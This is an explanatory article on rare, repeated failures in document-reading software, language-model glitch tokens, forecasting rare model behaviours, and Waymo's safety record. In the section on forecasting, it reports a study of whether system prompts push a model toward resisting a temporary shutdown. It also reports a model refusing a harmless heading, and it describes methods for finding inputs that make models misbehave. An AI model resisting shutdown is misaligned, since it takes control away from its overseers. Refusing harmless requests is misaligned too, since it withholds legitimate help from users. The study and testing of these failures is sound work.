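The copier saved its scans in JBIG2, a compressed format for black-and-white images. Software that writes this format can cut a page into small pieces, often single characters, and group the ones that look alike. It stores one piece from each group and pastes it wherever the others stood. The lossless version also stores how each original piece differed from its replacement, so the page can be reproduced exactly. Xerox's software apparently skipped that step. If a 6 was similar enough to an 8, the software pasted in the 8. At 200 dots per inch, a digit in 7-point type is only about 14 pixels tall, so a 6 and an 8 differ by only a few pixels.

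To reproduce the fault, Kriesel printed numbers in 7-point Arial, scanned them, ran text-recognition software on the scans and compared the results with the originals. That software also makes mistakes, so Kriesel had to check the differences by eye. Many sixes had become eights, while the sixes around them were unchanged. With the construction plan, a WorkCentre 7535 copier made the same errors every time, and a WorkCentre 7556 made different errors on each of three runs. Scanning the plan twice and comparing the copies would have revealed the fault in the 7556 but not in the 7535.

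The copier's wrong digits were sharp and in the right typeface because they came from elsewhere on the same page, so they didn't make a reader look again as a smudged digit would. Kriesel found them only where something else on the page contradicted them, such as the relative sizes of the rooms or the ascending order of a cost table in which 65 had become 85.

Xerox first said the problem would not occur at factory settings. Kriesel then reproduced it at the recommended compression setting and a finer resolution than Xerox required. On August 12, Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug in hundreds of thousands of machines. It released the first patches ten days later. The patches could not repair old scans because the files no longer held the original digits. In March 2015, Germany's federal information security office banned JBIG2 for archiving.

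### From a page to data

A modern system that reads an invoice has to turn the file into an image, find the blocks and tables, work out the reading order, convert each block to text and pick out the fields the company wants, such as the date and the total. Some systems analyse the layout first and then read each region. Others, which *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) calls end-to-end, use one network to convert the image directly to structured text. Either kind can repeat the same mistake each time it reads a document with the same layout.

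The file itself can cause the misreading. A PDF may contain an invisible layer of text behind the page image, often from an older text-recognition program. Software that reads this layer repeats the older program's mistakes, which a person who opens the file won't see. Pages may also be sideways. If a supplier always scans its invoices that way, software that doesn't turn them upright may misread them all.

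Tables are hard for software to read when one cell spans several columns. If the heading "Three months ended" covers two columns of figures but the software treats it as one column wide, the headings after it may shift by one place, so that every figure beyond that point has the wrong label. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar error in which the software splits a long row label across two cells and pushes the row's values one column to the right. On one medical bill, HunyuanOCR stretched the label in the total row from five columns to six and left out the total, $3,845.00.

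If a page has two columns of text, the software may read straight across, joining each line on the left to the line beside it on the right. On an invoice with the seller's address next to the buyer's, this would mix the two addresses, even if the software read every word correctly.

Faint scans can lose small marks such as decimal points, turning 52,287.47 into 5228747, a hundred times the amount. Errors can also occur on clean images. On one of a bill of lading (a shipping document), a system called GLM-OCR copied a total of $426,370 as $420,370, though it copied the same amount correctly where the document gave it in words.

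Finally, software can read every character correctly and still misinterpret the result. In Britain, 03/04/2026 means 3 April, and in the United States it means March 4. Software that assumes the American order will misread a British supplier's dates whenever the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, which happens on 132 days a year (36%). After the 12th, the first number is too high to be a month, so the software could detect the error. The same layout could therefore fail early in every month and work later on.

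### Scores by kind of page

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* introduces PureDocBench, a set of 1,475 generated pages of ten kinds. Each page comes in three versions with the same content: a clean image, a digitally damaged one, and a real recapture, such as a phone photograph of a printout. A system's overall score averages its scores for text, formulas and tables. Of the 58 systems tested, GLM-5.3-Flash scored highest across the three versions, with 79.7 out of 100.

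Average scores varied widely by kind of page, from 82.9 on academic pages to 42.0 on certificates, among the 53 systems with separate results for each kind. A small specialist model called FD-RL had the best certificate score, 68.9, but it scored 90.6 on academic pages. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 92.4 on academic pages, and since no system scored above 68.9 on certificates, it must have done at least 23 points worse on them. The certificate scores need some caution because formulas make up a third of each score but seldom appear on certificates, so a few formulas may count for as much as all the text.

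Because all three versions of a page have the same content, differences in a system's results come mainly from the image. Gemini 3.1 Pro misread a growth figure of +11% as 112% in an unevenly lit image of a hotel dashboard, but read it correctly in the other two versions. On average, systems scored 11.6 points lower on the recaptured pages than on the clean ones. TeleOCR had the best score on clean pages, 87.2, but fell to 69.1 on recaptured ones. Gemini 3.6 Flash fell only from 80.0 to 75.7, which was the best score on recaptured pages. A company that receives phone photographs but tests systems on clean PDFs could easily choose the wrong system.

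Human reviewers found 83 of the recaptured pages too blurred to read. Excluding these raised the scores by only 2.3 points on average, so most of the drop came from pages that people could still read.

*ParseBench-2* covers 4,317 pages and scores six skills separately. The table shows five of its ten leading systems and omits their scores for locating content on the page.

| System | Overall | Text | Formatting | Tables | Charts | Forms |
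|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | 90.1 | 90.3 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 92.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | 92.7 | 89.4 | 94.1 | 74.1 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (low) | 84.2 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 92.8 | 68.2 | 77.2 |
| Reducto | 83.9 | 81.9 | 82.8 | 84.9 | 89.1 | 80.9 |
| Datalab (Accurate) | 81.3 | 91.1 | 92.5 | 90.3 | 67.8 | 75.8 |

Doulcet and colleagues work for LlamaIndex, which makes LlamaParse, and they decided which errors count as serious. The ranking is therefore less informative than the differences between each system's own scores. Datalab's system, for example, scored 92.5 for formatting but 67.8 for charts.

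Even a score for one skill averages over very different pages. Reducto scored 82.8 for formatting overall but only 32.6 on pages with struck-out text. An otherwise perfect copy of these pages that left out all the strikethrough marks would score 14. A law firm that used such a system on marked-up contracts could often find deleted clauses shown as still in force.

### How a wrong digit disappears in a score

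Averages also hide errors within a page. The table score in the first version of ParseBench gave 98.7 to a 459-cell table with ten wrong numbers. On another page, Mistral's system invented a table of percentages, and an older text score gave that output 98.6, the same as an output without the invented table.

To prevent this, *ParseBench-2* takes the lower of two numbers:

Page score = min(*m*, *c*)

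Here *m* measures how much of the content the system recovered, and *c* is a cap that falls with each serious error. The scoring is designed to deduct at least ten points for a critical error, such as a wrong amount, however long the page is. The output with the invented table scored 58.7, and the other scored 100. Changing "30 days" to "60 days" in a short insurance notice lowers its score to 83.2.

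Other benchmarks use pass-or-fail checks that each test one property of the output, such as whether it contains a particular piece of text. One, olmOCR-Bench, has 7,010 checks on 1,403 pages. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a French benchmark that runs similar checks on 721 difficult pages. A single check can catch a wrong digit, but the overall pass rate gives a trivial fault the same weight as a serious one.

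The pass rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across pages. Suppose a system fails about 700 of the checks in olmOCR-Bench, or 10%. If each failure is on a different page, half the pages have one fault. If the failures come five to a page, 140 pages are useless and the rest pass every check. Most users would prefer the second pattern, but the system would be worthless to someone whose documents all look like those 140 pages.

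### Humanity's First Exam

A system that reads a page correctly once may still misread it the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three close variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

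The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols.

The exam tests isolated skills, and Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so its error rates don't measure how well models read a company's invoices or other paperwork. It also mostly concerns a different kind of failure, since the top five models succeeded at least once in every family, whereas a system may misread a supplier's layout every time.

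One correct reading is weak evidence that a document system will correctly read the same page again, or a slightly different one. More reasoning may do little to fix a misread table if the mistake comes from visual perception.

### One supplier among 10,000 invoices

Suppose a company's system reads 10,000 invoices and gets 150 wrong. One supplier sent 100 of the invoices, and the system misread every one.

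| Invoices from | Number | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one supplier | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Everyone else | 9,900 | 50 | 99.5% |
| All suppliers | 10,000 | 150 | 98.5% |

One supplier sends 1% of the invoices and accounts for two-thirds of the errors. An auditor who checks 200 invoices at random should find about three errors, which matches the overall error rate and looks reassuring. But the sample has about a 40% chance of containing fewer than two of that supplier's invoices, too few to show a pattern.

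Some users encounter the failure far more often than others, like the commuter who drives through a bad highway split every morning. If a café gets 40 of its 50 monthly invoices from this supplier, the same system will misread at least 80% of the café's invoices.

### Printing the same invoice forty ways

Testers can look for layouts that an AI misreads before users find them by putting the same content into many layouts. PureDocBench already uses most of the necessary tools. A language model writes each page as HTML, and a browser turns it into an image. The correct answers come from the HTML, and people check them.

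A tester could put the data from 50 invoices into each of 40 templates and run the resulting 2,000 pages through the system. At the prices in *ParseBench-2*, this would cost about $8 with the cheapest version of LlamaParse and $130 with Claude Opus 5.5. If one invoice fails in all 40 templates, the cause is more likely its content, such as an ambiguous date, than the layout. If 48 of the 50 invoices fail in one template, the template is probably the trigger, and the tester can change one of its features at a time, for example by splitting a merged heading, until the failures stop. Researchers testing TaxiNet did much the same when they switched off the simulator's shadows.

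The comparison has to ignore harmless differences, such as 1,250 versus 1250, or it will raise more false alarms than the tester can handle. The table score in the first ParseBench penalised 80% of the harmless variations that Doulcet and colleagues tried, while their new score penalised none.

A tester who doesn't have the correct answers for a real invoice can still shrink, rotate or photocopy it and check whether the AI's answers change. If two answers disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because errors can repeat. Kriesel's first copier made the same errors on every scan. Generated pages also have gaps, since a tester can only include templates that somebody has thought of. PureDocBench notes that its pages include little handwriting and few historical books.

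### Grouping corrections by layout

When users correct a document system's mistakes, the company gets a record much like that of a driver's intervention. Sorting these corrections by supplier would be enough in the example, but suppliers change their templates and many small firms use the same invoicing software, so it is better to sort by layout.

The company can group invoices by layout by giving each page a fingerprint. Simple software records the positions of the lines, the logo and printed labels such as "Invoice no." and "Total", rounds them to a coarse grid and ignores whatever changes from one invoice to the next. Pages with nearly the same fingerprint count as one layout. The fingerprint should come from the page image, not from the AI system's own reading of the layout, which may vary on the pages it misreads. This is simpler than slice discovery because the company already suspects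 which feature the errors share.

For each layout, the company divides the number of corrected pages by the number processed. A few corrections are enough to identify a problem layout. If the ordinary error rate is 0.5%, the chance that the first three invoices in a layout all fail by luck is 1 in 8 million. Even among 2,000 layouts, three failures out of three are almost certainly caused by the layout, so the company could have acted after the supplier's third invoice instead of its hundredth.

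Relying on users to report misread layouts works only if they notice the mistakes. Someone will probably correct a missing total, but a delivery date of March 4 instead of April 3 looks normal. A company therefore needs to check a few pages from each layout itself, including layouts that nobody has complained about.

### Testing on unfamiliar layouts

Developers often split their documents randomly into training and test sets. Most suppliers then appear in both, so the test mainly measures how well the system reads layouts it was trained on. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) warns that a reliability estimate is only as good as the reference answers and inputs behind it. The pneumonia network had the same problem at an unfamiliar hospital.

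A better test holds out whole layouts, so that all the pages in a layout go either to training or to testing. The developer should count layouts as well as pages. Suppose a system reads 1,000 pages in 50 unfamiliar layouts, and the developer finds no layout that it consistently misreads. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that the system would consistently misread fewer than 3 in 50 new layouts, or 6%. Using the page count instead would give 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%, which is far too low because pages in the same layout are not independent tests.

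### Confident mistakes and the cost of checking

Many document systems give each value a confidence score, and companies send values with low scores to a person to check. This works well for faint or smudged characters. But if the score reflects only how well the software recognised the characters, a clearly printed amount will get a high score even if the system puts it in the wrong column and attaches it to the wrong item.

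Suppose the company in the example has people check the 500 invoices with the lowest confidence, which takes about 17 hours at two minutes per invoice. They catch 40 of the 50 scattered errors but none of the supplier's 100, because its clear print keeps the confidence scores higher. Overall accuracy rises from 98.5% to 98.9%, but accuracy on the supplier's invoices stays at zero.

Checking all 10,000 invoices would take 333 hours. If they came in 500 layouts, checking three invoices from each would take 50 hours and would reveal the layout that is always misread. People could then process all the invoices from the supplier that uses it by hand in less than three and a half hours, which would remove two-thirds of the errors.

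Software can do some of the checking at almost no cost. It can add up the items on an invoice and compare the result with the total, or compare an amount in figures with the same amount in words. The second check would have caught GLM-OCR's error on the bill of lading. Kriesel found the copier's errors similarly, by comparing numbers with other information on the page. These checks can't help with values that appear only once, such as most invoice numbers.

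A second AI model is a less dependable reviewer. Doulcet and colleagues showed Claude Haiku 5.5 a page with two versions of its contents and asked which was better. It usually preferred a correct version to one with an error, but when both contained errors, it chose the one with the more serious error 29% of the time.

A document system can also mark a value as illegible instead of guessing. Doulcet and colleagues class this as a less serious error than a wrong value. Somebody still has to spend a couple of minutes on it, but they know where to look, while a wrong amount that looks normal may go straight to payment.

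## Strings of text that a language model cannot handle

In early 2023, ChatGPT could not repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp". When a user asked it to, it reliably answered "distribute". Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, listed more than a hundred strings that caused similar trouble in OpenAI's models.

### How a piece of text goes untrained

A language model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Most tokenizers build this list by byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the list, and repeats until the list is long enough. Common words become single tokens, while rare ones stay in several pieces. The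 vocabulary in OpenAI's *gpt-oss* has 201,088 tokens.

The model represents each token by an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Training gives the embedding useful values only if the token appears in the training text. But developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from a smaller sample of text. If a string is common in that sample but almost absent from the training text, it gets a token whose embedding is close to meaningless. Researchers call such tokens under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens if they make the model misbehave.

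SolidGoldMagikarp is a Reddit username. Readers of *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traced it and several other strings to a Reddit group whose members count upward together, one number per comment. Some members had posted tens of thousands of times or more, so their usernames probably appeared often enough in the tokenizer's sample to become tokens. OpenAI probably then filtered these counting comments out of the training text.

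A single document can add tokens to a vocabulary. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 to one file that demonstrated long variable names by repeating Latin filler text. Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. To build " TheNitromeFan", a tokenizer must first build " TheNitrome", which remains as a token even though it hardly ever appears without "Fan".

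### Asking a model to repeat 50,257 strings

Rumbelow and Watkins found the strings by accident. They were grouping the embeddings of the GPT vocabulary with k-means clustering and looked up the token nearest to the centre of each group. The same odd strings kept appearing, and many had embeddings close to the average for the whole vocabulary.

They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens and used software to discard those it repeated correctly, which left a few thousand. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, and 374 still failed. About 241 of those were word fragments that the model tended to complete, such as "ysics", which came back as "physics". The other 133 or so produced much stranger answers. GPT-3 replied "You're a jerk" to "StreamerBot", spelled "oreAndOnline" as "N-E-S-T-A-R-D", and sometimes answered that it couldn't hear the user.

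The same string could cause repeated failures with different wording. GPT-3 answered " guiActiveUn" with "You are not a robot" about as often as with "You are a banana", even though it was set to choose the most likely token every time. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected rounding errors, which can change which token is chosen when the most likely ones have nearly equal probabilities.

### Finding bad tokens from the weights

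Land and Bartolo developed a method that needs far fewer questions. It has three steps.

1. Remove tokens that the test can't handle, such as parts of a single character and tokens that the tokenizer never produces from ordinary text.
2. Rank the rest by a signal in the model's weights that shows how little training each token received.
3. Ask the model to repeat the most suspicious 2%, using several prompts. A token counts as faulty if the model gives it a probability below 1% in all of them.

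The signal that a token was unused in training depends on how the model stores its embeddings. Most models have one set for reading tokens and another for producing them. Training often shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and only the reading embeddings of tokens that appear in the text get updates that offset this. The reading embedding of an unused token therefore shrinks toward zero, and its length serves as the signal.

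Other models use one set for both purposes. Each training step makes wrong tokens less likely, so tokens that are never the right answer all get pushed in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, call the result *u*, and measure how far each token's embedding *E* points away from it:

Distance = 1 − (*E* · *u*)/(length of *E* × length of *u*)

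A distance near 0 means that the token points the same way as the unused ones and has probably had little training.

In tests of 24 models with openly available weights, typically 5% to 50% of the candidate tokens were faulty, which amounted to 0.1% to 1% of the whole vocabulary.

| Model | Vocabulary | Candidates tested | Confirmed faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
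| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 151,646 | 2,968 | 2,047 |

The table supports the explanation that faulty tokens come from a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's. GPT-NeoX used the same data for both and had only 10 faulty tokens. OLMo reused that tokenizer with different training data and had 178. Similarly, GPT-J reused GPT-2's tokenizer and had three times as many faulty tokens as GPT-2 XL.

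Land and Bartolo also ran the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens in OLMo to find out how many faulty ones the ranking missed. They found 191 faulty tokens, of which 175 were in the top 2% of the ranking, so testing only the top 2% finds 92% of them with a fiftieth of the questions. Only about 18% of these candidates were faulty, but the false alarms do little harm because the third step removes them.

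The ranking needs the model's weights, which companies often keep secret. Land and Bartolo therefore took faulty tokens from open models that share OpenAI's tokenizer and tried them on OpenAI's models. Every model they tried that was older than GPT-4o mishandled many of them. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary, but it contains new faulty tokens, including some that apparently came from Chinese advertisements.

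*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced GlitchHunter, which narrows the search by using the fact that glitch tokens tend to have similar embeddings. It used 73% fewer queries than an exhaustive search but found only 63% of the glitch tokens on average. GlitchMiner, summarised in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025), instead searches for tokens that leave the model most uncertain about what comes next.

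### Current models and a repair

Glitch tokens still occur in models newer than those in which people first noticed them. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model got any of these wrong. By that definition, 12% to 20% of the tokens in each model's vocabulary were glitch tokens.

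Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 faulty tokens in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The higher count doesn't mean that the problem has grown since 2024, because Tang and colleagues used a much broader test. Many models that can use a word correctly still miscount its letters.

But some of the failures matter in ordinary use. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library but described "fortawesome" as a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues also tested a sample of 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models on more practical tasks: answering a question about what the token names, copying the string exactly, and completing a name in computer code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens.

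Stopping the tokenizer from forming glitch tokens, so that the model receives those strings in smaller pieces, can increase the total number of glitch tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, this fixed 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 6.5% of the normal ones, which are far more numerous. Some normal tokens break because the tokenizer needs a glitch token to build them, as it needs "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure".

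GlitchPatch uses a lookup table to replace each known glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string. It does this after the tokenizer splits the text, so the tokenizer itself doesn't change. Software builds the table in advance by trying several sequences for each token and keeping the one that works best. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average and raised accuracy in the practical tasks from 45% to 68%. Text without a listed token reaches the model unchanged, so the repair can't introduce new errors there. Engineers have to rebuild the table whenever the model's weights change, which took up to about two hours on eight graphics processors.

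The evidence for glitch tokens in closed models is weaker. Tang and colleagues cite reports of them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but the Opus 5 report concerns ordinary words and a dash, which must be common in any training text. Tang, Qi and colleagues (*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, 2026) reported glitch tokens to nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What an exhaustive check can prove

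Testing each of 201,088 tokens with three questions takes about 600,000 short prompts, but a developer who runs them all knows every token that failed. A random sample can't provide that complete list. If 3,000 randomly chosen tokens all passed, then by the rule of three, the rest of the vocabulary could still contain about 200 bad ones.

The result holds only for the questions the tester asked, and only for one token at a time. This vocabulary allows about 40 billion pairs of tokens and about 10⁵³ sequences of ten. Nobody can check more than a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so developers need a way to estimate what they have missed.

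### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small set of test prompts to predict how badly a model will do on the worst of a much larger set. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability *p* of a bad answer, either by sampling many answers or by reading it directly from the model's calculations. This gives more information than recording only whether the prompt produced a bad answer, because a prompt that didn't produce one in testing may still produce one once in 100 tries.

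They convert each probability into a score:

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

The score rises with *p*. According to extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If *S*(*ψ*) is the share of prompts that score above *ψ*, then for high scores its logarithm lies close to a straight line:

ln *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

Here *a* is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. Among *n* prompts in real use, the worst should be roughly the one that only 1 in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* to 1/*n* gives its score, and reversing the first formula turns that back into a probability:

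*Q* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and forecast *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*))

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The tenth worst gives a bad answer once in 10,000 tries, and the worst once in 100. If the line through these two points continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will fail 10% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 32% of the time. The developer may never have seen a bad answer in testing, but can expect some user to send a prompt that fails about a third of the time.

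The test most relevant to accidental failures used system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before users arrive. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 of these for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions with two possible actions, one of them undesirable, such as resisting a change that would temporarily shut it down. They wanted to see whether any innocent set of instructions would make the undesirable choice likely, even with no user trying to provoke it.

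One method used results from 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the highest probability of the bad choice among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. Its forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The advantage was smaller when no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than the good one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. In those cases the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

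Forecasting how many system prompts would tip the model toward the bad choice was harder. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. A developer can still use an estimate within a factor of 11 to judge whether to expect a handful of bad cases or thousands.

The line is likely to predict poorly when the worst prompts in real use are of a different kind from the worst in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains a glitch token that makes the model fail nine times in ten. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including one. If it doesn't, all ten of the highest scores come from ordinary prompts, and the line fitted to them doesn't reflect the glitch token. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to capture the extreme tail, and that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which prompts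 are in the set.

They also assume that the test prompts come from the same mix as those in real use, which stops being true when people find new uses for a model. The largest deployment they simulated was at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while real services handle billions of prompts a day. A developer who has to sample answers can also miss rare failures, because a prompt that fails once in 1,000 tries will usually produce no failures in 100.

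A low forecast for the worst prompt doesn't mean that failures will be rare overall. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad answer, running each one once gives a 63% chance of at least one bad answer, even though no prompt is more likely to fail than the others. The forecast is most useful when a few prompts fail repeatedly.

### Using a model to explore a strange prompt

Developers can also search for bad prompts directly, much as engineers search a simulator for failures. Rumbelow and Watkins built a tool that adjusts a prompt step by step until the model is likely to produce a chosen output, but nothing in the method keeps the prompt realistic. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can find failures too rare to come up in practice. A search for failures that users would trigger by accident therefore has to stay close to what people really type.

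In July 2026, users noticed that Claude Opus 5 sometimes answered short, unfinished messages with long documents they hadn't asked for. *What Claude Saw Below* describes a Reddit thread about one such message, "see the below —". *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) describes an investigation in which Claude used 1,369 requests to study its own failure. Two of the findings did not hold up when a second model, GPT-5.6, reviewed them.

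Claude first varied the input. Three hyphens produced an average of 1,326 tokens and "##" produced 1,849, but two hyphens produced only 96, usually with a remark that the message looked empty. Three hyphens and "##" are commands in Markdown, a notation for formatting plain text. The equivalent of three hyphens in HTML, the language of web pages, had no such effect, so the trigger seemed to be Markdown rather than an empty message. These averages are rough, because ten identical requests produced between 17 and 4,867 tokens.

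Some answers began mid-word, which suggested that Claude was continuing the user's text instead of replying to it. To test this, Claude sent a blog post header that was cut off after the word "post". Answers began with "_id" and "_title", which turn the last word into "post_id" and "post_title". Hidden text leaking from the server would not have fitted the user's last word so well.

The result depended on the system prompt as well as the message. With no system prompt, a message of three hyphens produced a document in 7 to 10 of 12 tries. With "You are a helpful assistant", it produced one in 9 of 12. When the system prompt mentioned that Claude was chatting with a user, it produced none in 24 tries, although a true rate of up to about 12% is consistent with that. Differences in system prompts may explain why users in *Opus 5 Glitch Text* reported different results. One got strange answers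 to a version of "see the below" about 70% of the time, while another got none in more than 30 tries in the Claude app but did get them through the API.

The most specific trigger was a harmless heading that made the service refuse to answer. Claude changed one part of the heading at a time to find which part caused the refusal.

| Message | Refusals in 12 tries |
|---|---|
| # Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of | 12 |
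| # Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of Roads | 7 |
| # Maintenance Log 447: | 4 |
| # Survey Log 447: The Cartographer of | 1 |
| # Maintenance Log: The Cartographer of | 0 |
| # Maintenance Log 447: The Blacksmith of | 0 |

No single part explains the refusals. If the heading made no difference, a 12-to-0 split between two versions would happen by chance less than one time in a million. A tester who checked the words separately would have missed the problem, and nobody would have thought to put this combination on a list.

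This is one blogger's experiment on one model, and people had already found the original trigger. Finding a trigger without a known example is harder, partly because the software has to recognise a bad answer. This is easy with tokens because the right answer is the token itself. For open-ended prompts, another model usually has to judge the answers, and it may share the tested model's blind spots.

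### Grouping real conversations

A company that runs a popular model has a huge collection of ordinary prompts, but they contain private details such as people's medical worries, business plans and family quarrels. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that looks for patterns in conversations with Claude without staff having to read them.

A language model first summarises each conversation, for example by the task the user wanted done, with instructions to leave out personal details. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups them with k-means clustering. A model then describes each group, and further steps arrange the groups in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing assistance down to particular tasks. Analysts can also sort the groups by features such as language or the number of messages. To look for recurring failures, they could sort by how often users had to correct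 an answer or ask again.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes two further safeguards. The system removes groups with few conversations or users, such as fewer than 50 conversations, and another model checks each description for personal information. These safeguards are imperfect, since the paper is about how to extract private information from the results.

They also make rare failures harder to find. If a trigger appears in one conversation in 100,000 and the company analyses three million conversations a week, it will get about 30 examples, which a minimum group size of 50 would exclude. Analysing two weeks together would give about 60, which is enough if the software puts them all in the same group.

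Grouping conversations by their summaries may not reveal these strings, because summaries keep the topic of a conversation and lose the exact text. People might send "##" by mistake while working on recipes, contracts or code, and those conversations would end up in different groups. A summary might also replace "fortawesome" with "an icon library", or the summarising model might misread the string in the same way as the model under study. A company could catch such cases by having software count exact strings before anything is summarised, and show analysts only the strings that many different users sent shortly before correcting the model.

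## A good crash record and an "imminent hazard" order

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo, they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Less than five months later, California barred the cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo and California can both be right, because cars with a low average crash rate can still have a high chance of failing at a closed lane.

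### The crash record

Waymo counts its crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA. It compares them with human drivers' crashes in the same counties. Waymo shows the uncertainty as error bars, but readers can also estimate it roughly from the published figures.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (approximate 95% range) |
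|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

These ranges assume that crashes are independent and that the human rates are exact.

Waymo corrects the human injury rate in two ways, and both make its cars look better. It allows for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It also adjusts for location, because ride-hailing trips cluster in dense areas where human drivers crash more often. It divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its cars drive there. In data up to July 2024, this weighting raised the human rates by 18% to 29%, according to Waymo's release notes (2025).

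Both corrections are reasonable, and the main result holds without them. If the location adjustment still adds 29%, removing both corrections would lower the human injury rate to about 2 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 66% lower. The location adjustment does not account for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the insurers' institute IIHS independently compared automated vehicles' crashes with those of human drivers. Because companies report scrapes that human drivers would never report, the researchers read the incident descriptions and judged whether a "reasonable person" would have called the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 78% of the automated vehicles' incidents were too minor to meet that test. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of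 the remaining crashes than human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

The results for individual cities depend heavily on what researchers count. Carrier Management (2026) gives the IIHS reductions as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. Crashes rose 4% in Austin, where there were few of them. In Waymo's own injury figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90%. Waymo says that California's police records miss many crashes without injuries, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Los Angeles is also in California and still shows a large reduction in the IIHS results.

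Some of the reduction in injuries comes from driverless cars having nobody in them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless cars from several companies with crashes of similar severity involving human drivers. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that airbags deploy in empty cars too. The airbag figures are therefore better evidence than the injury figures that its cars avoid serious collisions.

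### The order

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit on November 11, 2026. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working. It also cited the three cars that entered a closure near Burlingame and the one that tried to pass a police roadblock. Waymo replied that neither incident had caused an injury or a collision.

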